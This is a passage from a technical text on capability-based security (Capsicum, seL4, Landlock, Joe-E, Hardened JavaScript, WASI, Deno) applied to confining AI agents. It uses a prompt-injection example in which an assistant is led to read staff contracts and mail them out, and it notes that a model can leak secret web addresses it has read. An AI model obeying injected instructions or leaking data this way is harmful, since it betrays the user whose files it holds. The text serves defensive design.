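Miller and colleagues call the claim that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent the "Equivalence Myth". They object that a register of subjects is difficult to keep, and that the two systems differ in how subjects refer to objects. An access control list points from the object to the subjects, so a subject needs some other way to refer to the object, usually a shared set of names such as file paths. The name is then separate from the permission, and an attacker can supply the name while the deputy supplies the permission. A capability points from the subject to the object, so a single reference can both identify the object and grant permission to use it.

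Access-control-list systems and capability systems also differ in who can change permissions. With access-control lists, someone who may edit one entry in a file's list can generally edit the whole list. In capability systems, each subject manages the permissions in its own list.

The objection is still partly right. Storing the matrix by rows does not remove ambient authority, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. If Tymshare had stored the compiler's permissions as a row containing STAT and BILL, and the compiler had still opened files by name, the same user could have destroyed the same records. Removing ambient authority depends on whether a request has to include the permission it uses. The matrix showed that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but it had no place to record for whom the compiler was writing.

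Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, objected in 2015 that an author can "demolish" almost any myth with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice, and he counted the paper by Miller and colleagues as an example. His objection is a fair challenge to any claim that such systems are practical to build and use, but it does not rebut the argument about names and permissions, which is a matter of logic. Hardy reported that capability systems at the company behind KeyKOS were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but he gave no figures and was a senior architect there.

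### Is it enough to forward the caller's identity?

If the problem is that the operating system checks only the deputy's identity, perhaps the deputy should also pass on its caller's identity. The system could then refuse an ordinary user's request for (SYSX)BILL. Whether this works depends on how the system uses the two identities. In Hardy's case, the compiler should be able to write its statistics to STAT, but a user without permission for BILL should not be able to make the compiler write to BILL.

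| Whose permissions must allow the request | Compiler writes statistics to STAT | User sends debugging output to BILL |
|---|---|---|
| Either the compiler's or the user's (Tymshare's original rule) | Allowed | Allowed, wrongly |
| The user's only | Refused, wrongly | Refused |
| Both | Refused, wrongly | Refused |
| Those the compiler selects for each file | Allowed | Refused |

The rule that both must allow the request resembles a method that some language runtimes have used. *Stack Inspection* describes its basic form, in which the system allows a request only if every function in the chain of calls that led to it has permission to make it. A trusted function then cannot write to its own log when an untrusted function calls it. The method therefore needs an override, and programmers have to decide correctly where to use it.

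Tymshare tried the rule in the last row. It added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing either the user's authority or its own before opening a file. This gave the right answers for STAT and BILL. But some of Tymshare's programs needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not obviously extend to the company's mechanisms for controlling things other than files.

Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* argues that access control lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals (parties with their own permissions) interact, because the information a decision requires is not carried from one message to the next.

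Close (2009) gave an example on a web-standards mailing list. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service. To print a photo, the photo site requests a print job from the printing site and receives the address of a new, empty file. It then asks the storage service to copy the photo into that file. If the printing site dishonestly replies with the address of another of the photo site's pictures, the photo site still sends the copy request as usual. The storage service correctly identifies the photo site, which is allowed to write to that picture, so the copy overwrites it. Every identity in this exchange is correct, but the service has no information showing that the destination came from the printing site.

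Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, replied that the photo site should not have trusted an identifier from a potentially hostile source. Close asked what check it should have made, since an honest printing site and a dishonest one would both send valid addresses at the same storage service. Hickson's advice could work in this case, because the photo site could compare the address with a list of its own pictures. But the list would have to cover everything the photo site may write to, including files that others have shared with it, and every site that accepts addresses from strangers would need a similar check. With capabilities, the printing site would have to send a reference that itself carries permission to write, and it has no such reference for the photo site's pictures.

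The same trick can expose secrets. In an example from Close (2010), a client copies a file on a storage service by reading from one address and writing to another. A dishonest service supplies a source address that the client can read but the service cannot. The client then fetches the private data and delivers it to the service.

Longer chains make forwarding harder. Karp and colleagues describe Alice asking Bob's backup service to save data, which it does by calling Carol's copy service. If the system checks only Carol's permissions, the copy will usually fail, because Carol has no access to Alice's data. Worse, Alice could name data that Carol is allowed to read but Alice is not. If the system instead forwards Alice's and Bob's identities, Carol's service can use any permission either of them has. With explicit authorisations, Alice gives Bob permission to read her data, and Bob passes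 that permission to Carol's service along with permission to write to the backup location. Carol's service then has the two permissions the copy requires.

A fixed list of resources for each task does not avoid the difficulty. Karp (2025) describes a system in which a user's request creates a transaction with a set list of resources, and no service working on that transaction may use anything else. Alice's list includes her data and the backup service but not the copy service, which she may never have heard of. Karp was told that calling another service does not count as adding authority, and he worried that this exception might allow a confused deputy. The same gap could appear in an agent's task grant whenever one tool calls another that the user did not list.

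Forwarding identities helps in simpler cases. A document server that has no files of its own, and takes every file name from the person it serves, can safely act with that person's permissions alone. Forwarding identities helps much less against prompt injection. In the invoice example, the forwarded identity would correctly show that the assistant is acting for the user. The user is entitled to read the staff contracts and to write to the supplier, so the file server and the mail server would allow the requests.

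## Object capabilities in operating systems

A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries permission to use it. Referring to files by capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing records. In an object-capability system, a program can affect the outside world only through the capabilities it holds. It therefore can't access anything it hasn't been given a capability for (premise 1), and the account it runs under doesn't grant it any access (premise 2).

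*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965), presented at a conference and published in a journal the following year, introduced capabilities. In its design, each process has its own list of capabilities for objects such as segments of memory. The paper only described the system, but universities soon tried to build it, and *Capability Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) describes early attempts at MIT and Chicago. Among later systems, Capsicum adds capabilities to an existing Unix system, while seL4 is a small kernel designed around them.

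### Capsicum: giving up names

Traditional Unix protects users from each other, but Anderson (2017) points out in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that users often need finer control, for example to share a single contact. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) extends FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system, to provide this control within a single user's account. It builds on file descriptors, which already carry their own permission, but an ordinary Unix process can also open files by name.

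A process enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`. The kernel then stops it from using global names, which all processes on the machine share, such as file paths, process IDs and network addresses. The process cannot leave capability mode, and any process it starts afterwards is also in that mode.

A process in capability mode can still open new files if it holds a descriptor for a directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the process can open `libc.so.7` relative to 4, but `../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd` both fail. The kernel rejects every path containing `..`, even one that would stay inside the directory, because two cooperating processes could otherwise rearrange the directories during the check and reach files outside it. WebAssembly's system interface uses directory handles in a similar way.

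An ordinary descriptor also carries too much permission, since even a read-only one lets its holder try to change the file's access settings. Capsicum can wrap a descriptor in a capability that allows only some of about 60 rights, such as read, write and seek (moving to another position in the file). A process can make a narrower capability from one it holds, but never a wider one. Passing on authority in a narrower form that the receiver cannot widen is called attenuation.

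The kernel checks rights in the one function that converts a descriptor number into the object it refers to. Watson and colleagues changed that function's parameters so that the compiler would report any place in the kernel they had overlooked, which gave them some assurance of complete mediation without having to find every path by hand.

### Opening first, then giving up the rest

The program `tcpdump` prints the traffic on a network. It has a long history of security flaws, because it has to interpret packets that anyone on the network may have written. Its structure suits Capsicum well. In simplified form, the converted program works like this:

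```
filter = compile(the user's pattern)
device = open(the packet capture device)   # by name, with ambient authority
limit(keyboard input, to: query status)
limit(screen output,  to: write, seek, query status)
cap_enter()                                # no more opening by name
repeat:
    packet = read(device)
    print(describe(packet))
```

Suppose a malformed packet lets an attacker take over the program inside the loop. The kernel refuses the attacker's attempts to open the user's files because each attempt begins with a path. The attacker's code also cannot open a new network connection.

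The call to `cap_enter` took two lines, including its error check. Capability mode stops a program from reaching anything by name, but it leaves open descriptors usable, so someone still has to check them. Watson and colleagues then listed `tcpdump`'s remaining descriptors and found that it could still read the user's terminal, including key presses, so they added the two limits on input and output. Their listing still shows the capture device open for reading and writing, with no limit on rights. FreeBSD programs can send packets through that device as well as receive them, so a hijacked `tcpdump` might still have been able to send data out.

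The conversion also stopped `tcpdump` from showing host names instead of numeric addresses. The library it used to look up names reads a configuration file on the first lookup. By then the program was in capability mode, so the kernel blocked the read. Watson and colleagues switched to a different library that sends lookups to a separate local program.

### What conversion cost in code and speed

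They converted four programs:

| Program | Purpose | Code changed | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---:|---|
| tcpdump | Prints network traffic | 2 to about 10 lines | None they could detect |
| dhclient | Obtains a network address | 2 lines | None they could detect |
| gzip | Compresses files | 409 lines (about 16%) | 2.37 ms per run |
| Chromium | Web browser | About 100 lines | Not reported |

`dhclient` and Chromium needed few changes because their developers had already split them into processes with different permissions. `gzip` had no such division, so Watson and colleagues moved its compression code into a separate process and wrote code to pass messages between the two. Most of the 409 changed lines handle those messages.

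Each operation on a descriptor wrapped by Capsicum took about 0.06 microseconds longer than on an ordinary one, or about 0.06 seconds per million calls. Capsicum also added a fixed startup delay of 2.37 milliseconds to `gzip`, but with files of around 512 kilobytes, the versions with and without Capsicum were within 5 per cent of each other. These are the designers' own measurements on 2010 hardware, but they make it unlikely that speed alone would stop anyone from using Capsicum.

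### seL4: a kernel built around capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does little more than manage memory, processor time and messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. According to Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, the only system call that needs no capability is the one by which a thread (a running sequence of instructions) gives up the rest of its turn on the processor.

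The kernel keeps capabilities in tables called CNodes. A thread refers to a capability by the address of its slot in these tables, much as a Unix process refers to an open file by number.

The kernel does not provide files, so a file server has to implement them using messages. For example, to give the invoice assistant access to one invoice, the server creates an endpoint, an object through which threads exchange messages, and makes a capability to it with the badge 17. The kernel attaches this number to every message the assistant sends through that capability, and the assistant cannot change it. When a message arrives with badge 17, the server reads the invoice it has associated with that number. The kernel guarantees that the badge is authentic, but the server's code has to ensure that badge 17 never gives access to the staff contracts.

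A holder can copy many kinds of capability or "mint" a new one with fewer rights. If it asks for more rights than the original has, the kernel silently gives the new capability only the original's rights. A thread can also send capabilities to another thread in a message, but only through an endpoint capability that includes the "grant" right. If that right is missing, the kernel delivers the message without the capabilities.

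At first, only the creator of a new object can access it, so nobody has to write a rule to keep other programs out. When the machine starts, the kernel gives the initial thread capabilities to all the memory the kernel does not need itself. To create an object, a program must hold a capability to enough unused memory. It then receives full authority over the new object and can pass on all or part of that authority.

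### What the proofs establish

seL4 is best known for its machine-checked proofs, mathematical proofs that a computer has verified step by step. The seL4 Foundation describes a chain of them from a high-level specification down to the binary code that the processor runs. They show that the kernel behaves as its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of programming errors, such as buffer overflows. Further proofs concern the leaking of information between programs.

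According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware, the handwritten assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches and address-translation tables, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They no longer assume a correct compiler, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output at moderate optimisation levels. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, says the information-flow proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing channels, in which one program signals to another through how long its operations take.

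As with Cedar, seL4's proofs do not cover people's choices about who gets which permission, but the guarantee is much stronger than Capsicum's. The first verified version of seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, whereas Watson and colleagues put the FreeBSD kernel at 3.8 million lines. An error in any line of the FreeBSD kernel might let a process escape from capability mode.

### Can capabilities confine information?

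A secret may seem impossible to contain if holders can pass capabilities on. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability system could not enforce the usual military rules, under which nobody may read above their clearance or write below it. Miller and colleagues retell his attack in four steps.

1. Alice has low clearance and may read and write the memory segment Low. Bob has high clearance and may read both Low and the segment High, but may write only to High.
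2. Alice stores her capability to write to Low inside Low itself.
3. Bob, who may read Low, takes out the capability.
4. Bob uses it to copy a secret from High into Low, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues reply that step 3 works only if permission to read data also allows picking up capabilities. Most capability systems separate the two. If Bob may read only data from Low, he can see whatever data Alice writes there but can't obtain her capability. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any system that controls data and capability transfer separately can enforce the military rules. seL4 uses its "grant" right to separate them for messages.

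This answers the claim about capability systems in general, but Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert was right about systems in which a capability is just a string of bits. In such systems, any channel that carries data can also carry capabilities unless the designers add further protection. Waterken's secret web addresses are capabilities of this kind, and a language model that has read one can repeat it in any message it writes.

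Confining information takes more than controlling who can obtain a capability. If an AI assistant can read a secret and write to someone outside, it can send the secret without giving anybody a capability. To prevent this, a designer must give the program that reads the secret no path to the outside, and must still worry about timing channels.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

The other long-standing objection is that nobody can withdraw a capability from its holder. An administrator can delete Bob from a file's access-control list, but Bob's capabilities are kept in his own list. Miller and colleagues accept that capabilities "are not literally revocable" in the systems they discuss, but they describe a way to withdraw the access a capability gives.

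The user gives the assistant a reference to a forwarder rather than a direct reference to an invoice. The forwarder is a small program that passes each request on to the file, and the user keeps a separate reference that can switch it off. Once it is off, the assistant still holds its capability but cannot use it to reach the invoice, and neither can anyone the assistant passed it to. Redell described this method in 1974. To limit the delay from extra forwarding steps, KeyKOS and its successor EROS store the destination of each chain of forwarders.

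seL4 goes further and deletes the capabilities themselves. Its kernel records which capabilities came from which in a derivation tree. When a holder revokes a capability, the kernel deletes everything derived from it, in every program's tables, and leaves the original in place. If the file server keeps the original capability with badge 17 and gives the assistant a copy, it can later remove that copy along with any that the assistant has passed to helpers.

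For most kinds of object, the assistant cannot revoke only the copy it gave to a helper, because the tree has just one level below an original and the kernel records a copy of a copy as a sibling. The server can remove both copies at once. In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, a developer on the seL4 mailing list asked for a chain in which each holder could revoke what it had passed on. An assistant that wants this control has to put a forwarder between itself and the helper. Revocation can also stop partway if it destroys the thread carrying it out or the table that holds the original capability. Grosvenor and Walker advise programmers to arrange their systems so that neither can happen.

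Capsicum has a blunter way to withdraw permissions. A program that starts another process through Capsicum's own call receives a descriptor for it, and closing that descriptor ends the process. The process loses all its permissions at once, but any capabilities it has passed elsewhere survive.

Capabilities can be revoked, but this can be less convenient than removing access through an access-control list. With a list, an administrator can remove a user's entry without knowing how the user got it. With capabilities, whoever grants one must keep a means of revoking it, and if they use a forwarder, they must set it up before granting the capability. In both systems, users may still remember what they read before losing access.

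### Labels and paths: SELinux and Landlock

On Linux, SELinux also denies access by default. It labels each process and object, and the kernel refuses any operation that a central policy does not allow for those labels. Authority is still ambient, however, because a process requests a file by its path and the labels supply the permission.

Watson and colleagues compared six ways of restricting the Chromium processes that draw web pages. The Windows version took 22,350 lines, the SELinux version 200 and the Capsicum version 100. The SELinux and Capsicum versions differ mainly in what they allow. Fedora Linux's SELinux policy gave all these processes the same label and let them read every file in `/etc`, a directory of system settings. SELinux can express much narrower rules, but Watson and colleagues found that people avoid writing them because they are hard to maintain. The researchers designed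 Capsicum, a rival system, and were judging a policy from 2010, but the shared label does illustrate their point.

Watson and colleagues also credit central policies with two advantages. Fixed rules on where information may flow help prevent confused-deputy attacks, because they block a forbidden transfer no matter who supplied the file's name. Auditors can also examine a central policy as a document, whereas Capsicum spreads the equivalent decisions through each program's code. The researchers suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

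Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, lets any user apply a set of rules to their own processes without an administrator. Its goal is to restrict "ambient rights", such as access to the whole file system (Salaün, 2021, *Landlock*). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, file rules apply to a directory and everything below it, and network rules apply to specific TCP ports. The restrictions also bind every process that a restricted process later starts, and further rules can only tighten them.

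By default, Landlock denies only the kinds of operation that a set of rules declares it will handle, and it adds no restrictions to other operations. The Linux kernel documentation also recommends that programs on older kernels apply whatever restrictions are available and keep running. This protects more users than refusing to run would, but the same program can have wider permissions on one machine than on another.

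| | Who holds the authority | How a new object gets covered | How a program passes authority on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Each process, in its descriptors | Its creator holds it; a directory capability also covers new files below that directory | By sending a descriptor, possibly with fewer rights |
| seL4 | Each thread, in tables that the kernel keeps | Only its creator holds it at first | By sending a capability, if it has the "grant" right |
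| SELinux | The policy, through labels | The object receives a label | A change to the policy needs an administrator |
| Landlock | The user's account, minus what the rules remove | It falls under the rules for its directory | Processes it starts inherit the remaining access |

For the invoice task, a harness could use Landlock to confine the assistant to the March folder. Every script the assistant starts would inherit this limit, which addresses NVIDIA's concern about subprocesses that a harness cannot monitor. But any script could still open any file in the folder by name, including one the user never meant to share. With Capsicum, the harness could open the three invoices and pass only those to the assistant.

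### Why capability systems stayed rare

In 2010, Watson and colleagues wrote that operating-system capabilities had not been widely deployed. Researchers had mostly built them into microkernels, while the makers of mass-market systems preferred larger, faster kernels. Capsicum's small slowdown shows that capabilities don't require a microkernel. Watson and colleagues identified the work of adapting programs as the largest obstacle.

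Unix programs depend on global names in ways their programmers may never have considered, even to start another program. A typical executable contains the path of the linker, a second program that loads the executable's libraries. A process in capability mode cannot open that path, so Watson and colleagues had to supply a modified linker and pass it descriptors for the library directories.

Splitting a program can also introduce errors that no tool reports. In its first test, the converted `gzip` ran faster than the original because it was using the wrong algorithm. The compression level was stored in a variable that existed in both processes, but its value had not been copied across, and the compiler reported no error. An alternative considered was to put the division inside the compression library, which would have protected every program that uses it. But the library exchanges blocks of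 memory with its caller instead of file descriptors, and copying those blocks between processes would add more overhead as files grew.

Under Capsicum, a program that never calls `cap_enter` keeps all its ambient authority. FreeBSD could therefore adopt Capsicum without breaking existing software, but users gain protection only when programmers adapt a program to use it. The seL4 kernel does not provide the Unix `open` call. To support Unix programs that open files by path, someone has to write a layer that provides files and names. Plash, an experimental Unix shell by Mark Seaborn, opened the files named in a command and ran the command itself in a sandbox, so simple programs could run almost unchanged. Programs that do more than process their inputs, as `gzip` does when used on its own, still caused difficulties.

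Agents that write and run code make this problem worse. A programmer could work out what `tcpdump` needed before its loop began, but a coding agent may start a compiler, a package installer and a test program within a minute, and each opens files by name. Many of these tools would fail in capability mode until somebody adapted them. Landlock lets them run unmodified as long as the rules cover the files they need, but it leaves ambient authority in place inside the boundary.

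## Object capabilities in programming languages and runtimes

Capsicum and seL4 control what a whole process or thread can reach. But one process usually contains packages by many authors, and on most systems they all share its permissions. A program that totals invoices might use one package to read PDF files and another to format dates. If the program can read the staff contracts, the date package can read them too.

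A programming language can divide authority within a process. In an object-oriented language, an object combines data with functions that work on it. Objects can call each other's functions, so the same object can be both a subject and an object in the access matrix. If the only way to affect an object is through a reference to it, each reference is a capability.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

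*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), the dissertation that presents the programming language E, lists every way one object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol. The examples here are in JavaScript.

With initial conditions, Bob already has the reference when the program starts:

```
start({ bob, carol });              // bob already refers to carol
```

With parenthood, Bob creates Carol. At that moment, no other object can reach her:

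```
const carol = makeCounter();        // this line is part of bob's code
```

With endowment, a third object, Alice, creates Bob and builds her own reference to Carol into him:

```
const bob = { report: () => carol.value() };   // part of alice's code
```

With introduction, all three objects already exist, and Alice sends Bob a reference to Carol in a message:

```
bob.use(carol);                     // part of alice's code
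```

Alice needs references to both Bob and Carol to introduce them. She passes Bob her reference to Carol, as the shell passes open files to `cat`. If she sent only the string "carol", Bob could do nothing with it.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects the date package to the mail service, and no other object can reach both, the package can never send mail. A reviewer can confirm this from the references without reading the package's code.

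Object-capability rules govern references, which a program cannot obtain by calculation. They do not cover plain data such as numbers and strings. Miller points out that anyone who can work out a number can have it, even if it is someone's private key.

### What a language has to give up

Most object-oriented languages come close to these rules but offer ways around them. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so code can forge a reference by guessing an address in memory. Java prevents this, but its static variables belong to a class instead of an object, and code anywhere in the program may be able to use them. Two packages that were never given references to each other can still exchange references by storing them in such a variable.

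Java's standard library also lets all code reach resources outside the program. The expression `new File("/finance/contracts.pdf")` turns a string into an object that can read, change or delete the file. A package can evaluate it without being given a reference to the file. This is ambient authority because the package needs only the process's permissions.

JavaScript has a further problem with its built-in objects. All ordinary arrays in a program take functions such as `push`, which adds an item, from one shared object. Any package can replace them:

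```
const stolen = [];
const originalPush = Array.prototype.push;
Array.prototype.push = function (item) {
  stolen[stolen.length] = item;           // keep a copy
  return originalPush.call(this, item);   // then work as usual
};
```

After this code runs, the package that contains it receives a copy of each item that other packages add to a list with a simple call to `push`. If an item is a reference to the mail service, the package can send mail, although nobody meant to give it that reference.

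### Joe-E: taking features out of Java

*Joe-E*, by Mettler, Wagner and Close, turns Java into an object-capability language by removing features. A checker rejects source code outside the permitted subset, and programs that pass run on ordinary Java. Static variables may hold only data that can never change, and programs may not define native methods, which are machine-code functions that can bypass Java's protections.

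Joe-E programs can also use only approved parts of Java's library. Mettler and colleagues call choosing these parts "taming", and it revealed some unexpected ways for programs to reach files. A reference to a folder should give access only to that folder and its contents, but Java's `getParentFile()` returns the folder above, so a program can reach the whole disk by calling it repeatedly. Another function, `new File(folder, name)`, normally finds a file inside a folder. If the folder is null (no object at all), Java treats the name as a full path, so the program can open any file. Joe-E bans both functions and replaces the second with a version that rejects null.

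A single mistake in taming can undo the protection. Mettler and colleagues report that a security review of a browser written in E found several unsafe functions that E's designers had approved by accident. They count the difficulty of taming as a substantial weakness of their own approach.

References can also escape through exceptions. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob calls Chuck, passing him a private reference. If Chuck throws an exception containing that reference and Bob does not catch it, both the exception and the reference reach Alice. Joe-E prevents this by requiring exceptions to be immutable, so they cannot carry capabilities.

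These restrictions let a reviewer check a security property by reading very little code. Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image decoder downloaded as a plug-in. It receives bytes and returns pixels, and its declared type guarantees that it keeps no mutable data. Even a malicious decoder therefore cannot send a picture over the network or store it while decoding the next one. It can still return the wrong picture, and it can run forever or use up memory because Joe-E does not limit either.

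Mettler and colleagues converted an HTML parser of over 10,000 lines to Joe-E. They also used it for about 13,000 lines of the Waterken web server, alongside 4,000 lines of ordinary Java. The restrictions caused them no serious problems, but they had designed the language and already knew the programming style it requires. They expected most programmers to need training. They intended Joe-E for new code because existing Java programs rarely fit its rules.

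### Hardened JavaScript: frozen built-ins and compartments

The same ideas later reached JavaScript. According to Wikipedia's *Joe-E*, Joe-E influenced Caja, a subset of JavaScript. Hardened JavaScript continues Caja's work. Its developers have proposed it to the committee that standardises JavaScript, and programmers can already use it through a library. The library's documentation, *SES*, describes three main functions.

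`lockdown()` freezes the built-in objects that all code in the program shares. The attempt to replace `push` then fails.

`harden(object)` freezes an object and everything that other code can reach through its properties. This prevents one recipient of the object from replacing a function that another recipient will call. The object can still hold data that changes. For example, a hardened counter can keep counting because its function can update a variable that other code cannot reach.

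`Compartment` creates a separate environment for running code, with its own global variables. A new compartment has no functions for using files or the network. It also lacks the clock and the random-number generator, because packages could use either as a covert channel. Whoever creates the compartment chooses which objects to add and which modules (files of code) it may load.

A program needs both `lockdown` and compartments. `lockdown` leaves powerful functions in the original global scope, so a package that runs there can still use them. Any package that runs before `lockdown` could tamper with the built-ins, so the developer has to trust it completely.

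Most existing JavaScript libraries can run this way. The usual problem is code that tries to set a property on its own object when a frozen built-in already has a property of that name. The assignment fails, and the library's maintainer has to replace it with a slightly longer statement. Deciding which objects each package should receive is a separate job. LavaMoat, a set of tools for defending against malicious packages, lets users record these decisions in policies.

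The blockchain company Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask rely on the library in their products. In June 2021, three engineers spent four weeks looking for vulnerabilities in one version of the code and found none that the developers did not already know about. That result was encouraging, but a vulnerability later listed in the public database OSV, *CVE-2025-32792*, affects many releases of the library and related packages.

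### A logging library that can only append

Mettler and colleagues use an append-only log to introduce Joe-E. A similar log in Hardened JavaScript could look like this, in simplified form:

```
lockdown();

function makeWriter(file) {
  return harden({
    append(text) {
      if (typeof text !== "string") throw TypeError("text only");
      file.write(text + "\n");
    },
  });
}

const compartment = new Compartment({
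  globals: { writer: makeWriter(logFile) },
});
compartment.evaluate(loggingLibrary);
```

The start-up code opens a file for appending and holds a reference to it, `logFile`. It gives this reference to the writer, then endows the compartment with the writer. The logging library can call `writer.append("Read invoice 1")`, but it cannot reach the file through the writer because `file` is a private variable of `makeWriter`.

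If an attacker took over the library's next release, the new code could write false entries or fill the disk with them, but it could not read earlier entries, open the staff contracts or send anything over the network. In an ordinary JavaScript program, the same code could do any of these things that the user's account is allowed to do.

Even a writer this short requires care. `append` checks that its argument is a string, because converting any other object to text could unexpectedly run the library's code in the middle of the call. `append` also returns nothing, because the result of `file.write` might be the file object, and returning it would give the library the file. An exception from `file.write` could leak the file too, because JavaScript has no equivalent of Joe-E's rule that exceptions must be immutable.

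### A reference with a switch

The application may want to stop the library from writing later on. Redell's forwarder, which capability operating systems use for revocation, takes only a few lines in a programming language. Miller calls it the caretaker pattern and gives a version in E. This one is for the log:

```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const caretaker = harden({
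    append(text) {
      if (!enabled) throw Error("disabled");
      target.append(text);
    },
  });
  const gate = harden({
    disable() { enabled = false; },
  });
  return { caretaker, gate };
}
```

The application gives the library `caretaker` and keeps `gate`. Both use the same private variable, `enabled`, so the library's calls fail once the application calls `gate.disable()`. A caretaker can also apply other conditions, such as a limit on the number of entries.

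A caretaker controls only the reference it wraps. If a library opens `invoice-1.pdf` through a caretaker for a folder, and the folder returns a direct reference to the file, the library can still use that reference after the application disables the caretaker. Miller's solution is a membrane, which puts a caretaker around every reference that passes through it in either direction. The membrane leaves plain data unwrapped, and a single switch disables all of its caretakers.

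Caretakers make audits harder. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer should have a list of every subject with permission to access a given object. Miller observes that such a list would omit any subject that reaches the object through a caretaker, because that subject has permission only on the caretaker. An auditor who wants to know who can write to the log therefore has to read the code of the objects that hold references to it.

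### WASI: directories that the host has already opened

Hardened JavaScript works only for JavaScript, whereas WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. A WebAssembly module (a unit of compiled code) can affect the outside world only through functions provided by its host, the program that runs it. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions for files, networking and other services.

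WASI's *Security* describes the default as "no capability handle". A handle is a reference to an open resource. To let a module read the March invoices, the host opens the March folder before the module starts and supplies a handle for it. With simplified names, the module can then make these calls:

```
open_at(march, "invoice-1.pdf")      // succeeds
open_at(march, "../contracts.pdf")   // refused: outside the folder
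```

According to WASI's earlier design principles, a module should not be able to obtain a handle just by supplying a name. It has to receive a handle or derive one from a handle it already holds.

Existing programs open files by path, and Voigt explains in a blog post how WASI supports this. A support library inside the module keeps a list of the folders that the host has opened. When the program calls `open` with a path, the library finds the matching folder and supplies its handle. Many programs can therefore keep their file-handling code when compiled for WASI, which avoids much of the work that Capsicum requires.

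But this convenience restores ambient authority inside the module. If a programmer compiles the date package and the PDF package into the same module, either package can open any March invoice by name. To separate them, the programmer has to build each as its own component, a larger unit that newer versions of WASI support. One running component cannot use another's handles unless it receives them explicitly. WASI's current principles allow some functions that need no handle, although designers are supposed to use them sparingly.

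### Deno: one set of permissions for all the code on a thread

Deno runs JavaScript and TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript with type declarations. It refuses access to files, the network and other programs unless the user permits it. Deno's *Security and permissions* and its reference page, Deno's *Permissions*, explain how the user grants access with options on the command line:

```
deno run --allow-read=/finance/march \
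         --allow-net=mail.example.com total.js
```

The program can read the March folder and contact one mail server. If it tries to read a file outside that folder, Deno prompts the user for permission, or denies access if there is no terminal.

These permissions are much narrower than those of the user's account, but all code on the same thread shares them, so the date package can also read the invoices and contact the mail server. A programmer can give a package fewer permissions by moving it to a worker, which is a separate thread.

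Deno grants file permissions by path, even if the path leads to another location through a symbolic link (a file that points elsewhere). If a program has permission to read a March folder that already contains a symbolic link to staff contracts, it can also read the contracts. Deno makes exceptions for some sensitive system paths, and a program can create such links only if it has full permission to read and write files.

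Deno's `--allow-run` option, which lets a program start other programs, is riskier still because those programs do not inherit Deno's restrictions. Deno therefore advises users to treat the option as equivalent to allowing everything. A coding agent needs this permission to run a compiler or a test program.

An operator can also hand all of Deno's permission decisions to a separate program, called a permission broker. Deno sends the broker each request and ends the process if the broker fails, as default denial requires. Each request identifies the process, the kind of permission and usually a value such as the file path, but not the package that made the request. The broker therefore cannot give the PDF package access to a file while denying it to the date package.

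### Java's Security Manager

Java once tried to give packages in the same process different permissions while still letting them refer to files by ordinary names. An administrator could assign permissions to code according to where it came from. Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager used stack inspection to check that every function in the current chain of calls had the required permission. A trusted library could exempt its callers from this check by calling `doPrivileged`, for example to write to its own log on behalf of an untrusted plug-in.

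The override can create another confused deputy if a trusted library uses it to open a file that an untrusted plug-in has named. Stack inspection also does not check functions that have already returned. If the plug-in returns a file name and the application opens the file later, Java checks only the application's permissions because the plug-in is no longer on the call stack.

The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0. In Java 17, OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked it for removal, and in Java 24, *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) permanently disabled it. Existing libraries can still call functions such as `doPrivileged`, but applications can no longer switch the Security Manager on. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a future release will remove the remaining functions.

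Mullan and Buckley write that the Security Manager had not been the main protection for client-side Java for many years, that people rarely used it on servers, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Low use and a high maintenance burden do not show that stack inspection failed at its task. Object-capability languages can face the same problems, since E and Joe-E never became widely used either, and somebody has to keep a tamed library up to date for as long as people depend on it.

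### The designs compared

| | Joe-E | Hardened JavaScript | WASI | Deno | Java Security Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No outside access | No outside access in a new compartment | No handles | No access to files or network | Off unless an application enabled it |
| Unit that holds authority | Object | Object; a compartment holds the first references | Module or component | Thread | Code from one source |
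| Granularity | Any function a programmer can write | Any function a programmer can write | Folder, file or other resource | Path, host or program name | Operation and name, such as reading one path |
| Passing authority on | Pass a reference | Pass a reference | Pass a handle to another component | Start a worker with some of the permissions | `doPrivileged` applies a library's permissions for its caller |
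| Withdrawal | Caretaker | Caretaker | The host stops the module or makes its own functions refuse | The program gives up a permission, or a broker starts refusing | A change of policy |
| Porting cost | Rewriting most existing code | Small repairs, plus choosing objects for each package | Compiling again; more work to split a program into components | Choosing options; moving code to workers for finer control | Writing policies and adding `doPrivileged` calls |

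An operator can combine these designs. For example, a harness could run a JavaScript tool in a compartment under Deno. The compartment would keep one package from using everything that Deno allows, and Deno would still limit what the whole program could reach if the compartment failed.

### References for an agent's tools

Agent harnesses today mostly pass names to their tools, but they could pass references instead. For the invoice task, a harness would open the three files and create an object that can send mail only to Dana. It would keep these four references in a table and show the model only their labels:

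```
model writes:     read_file({ file: "invoice-1" })
harness finds:    invoice-1 → open file, reading only
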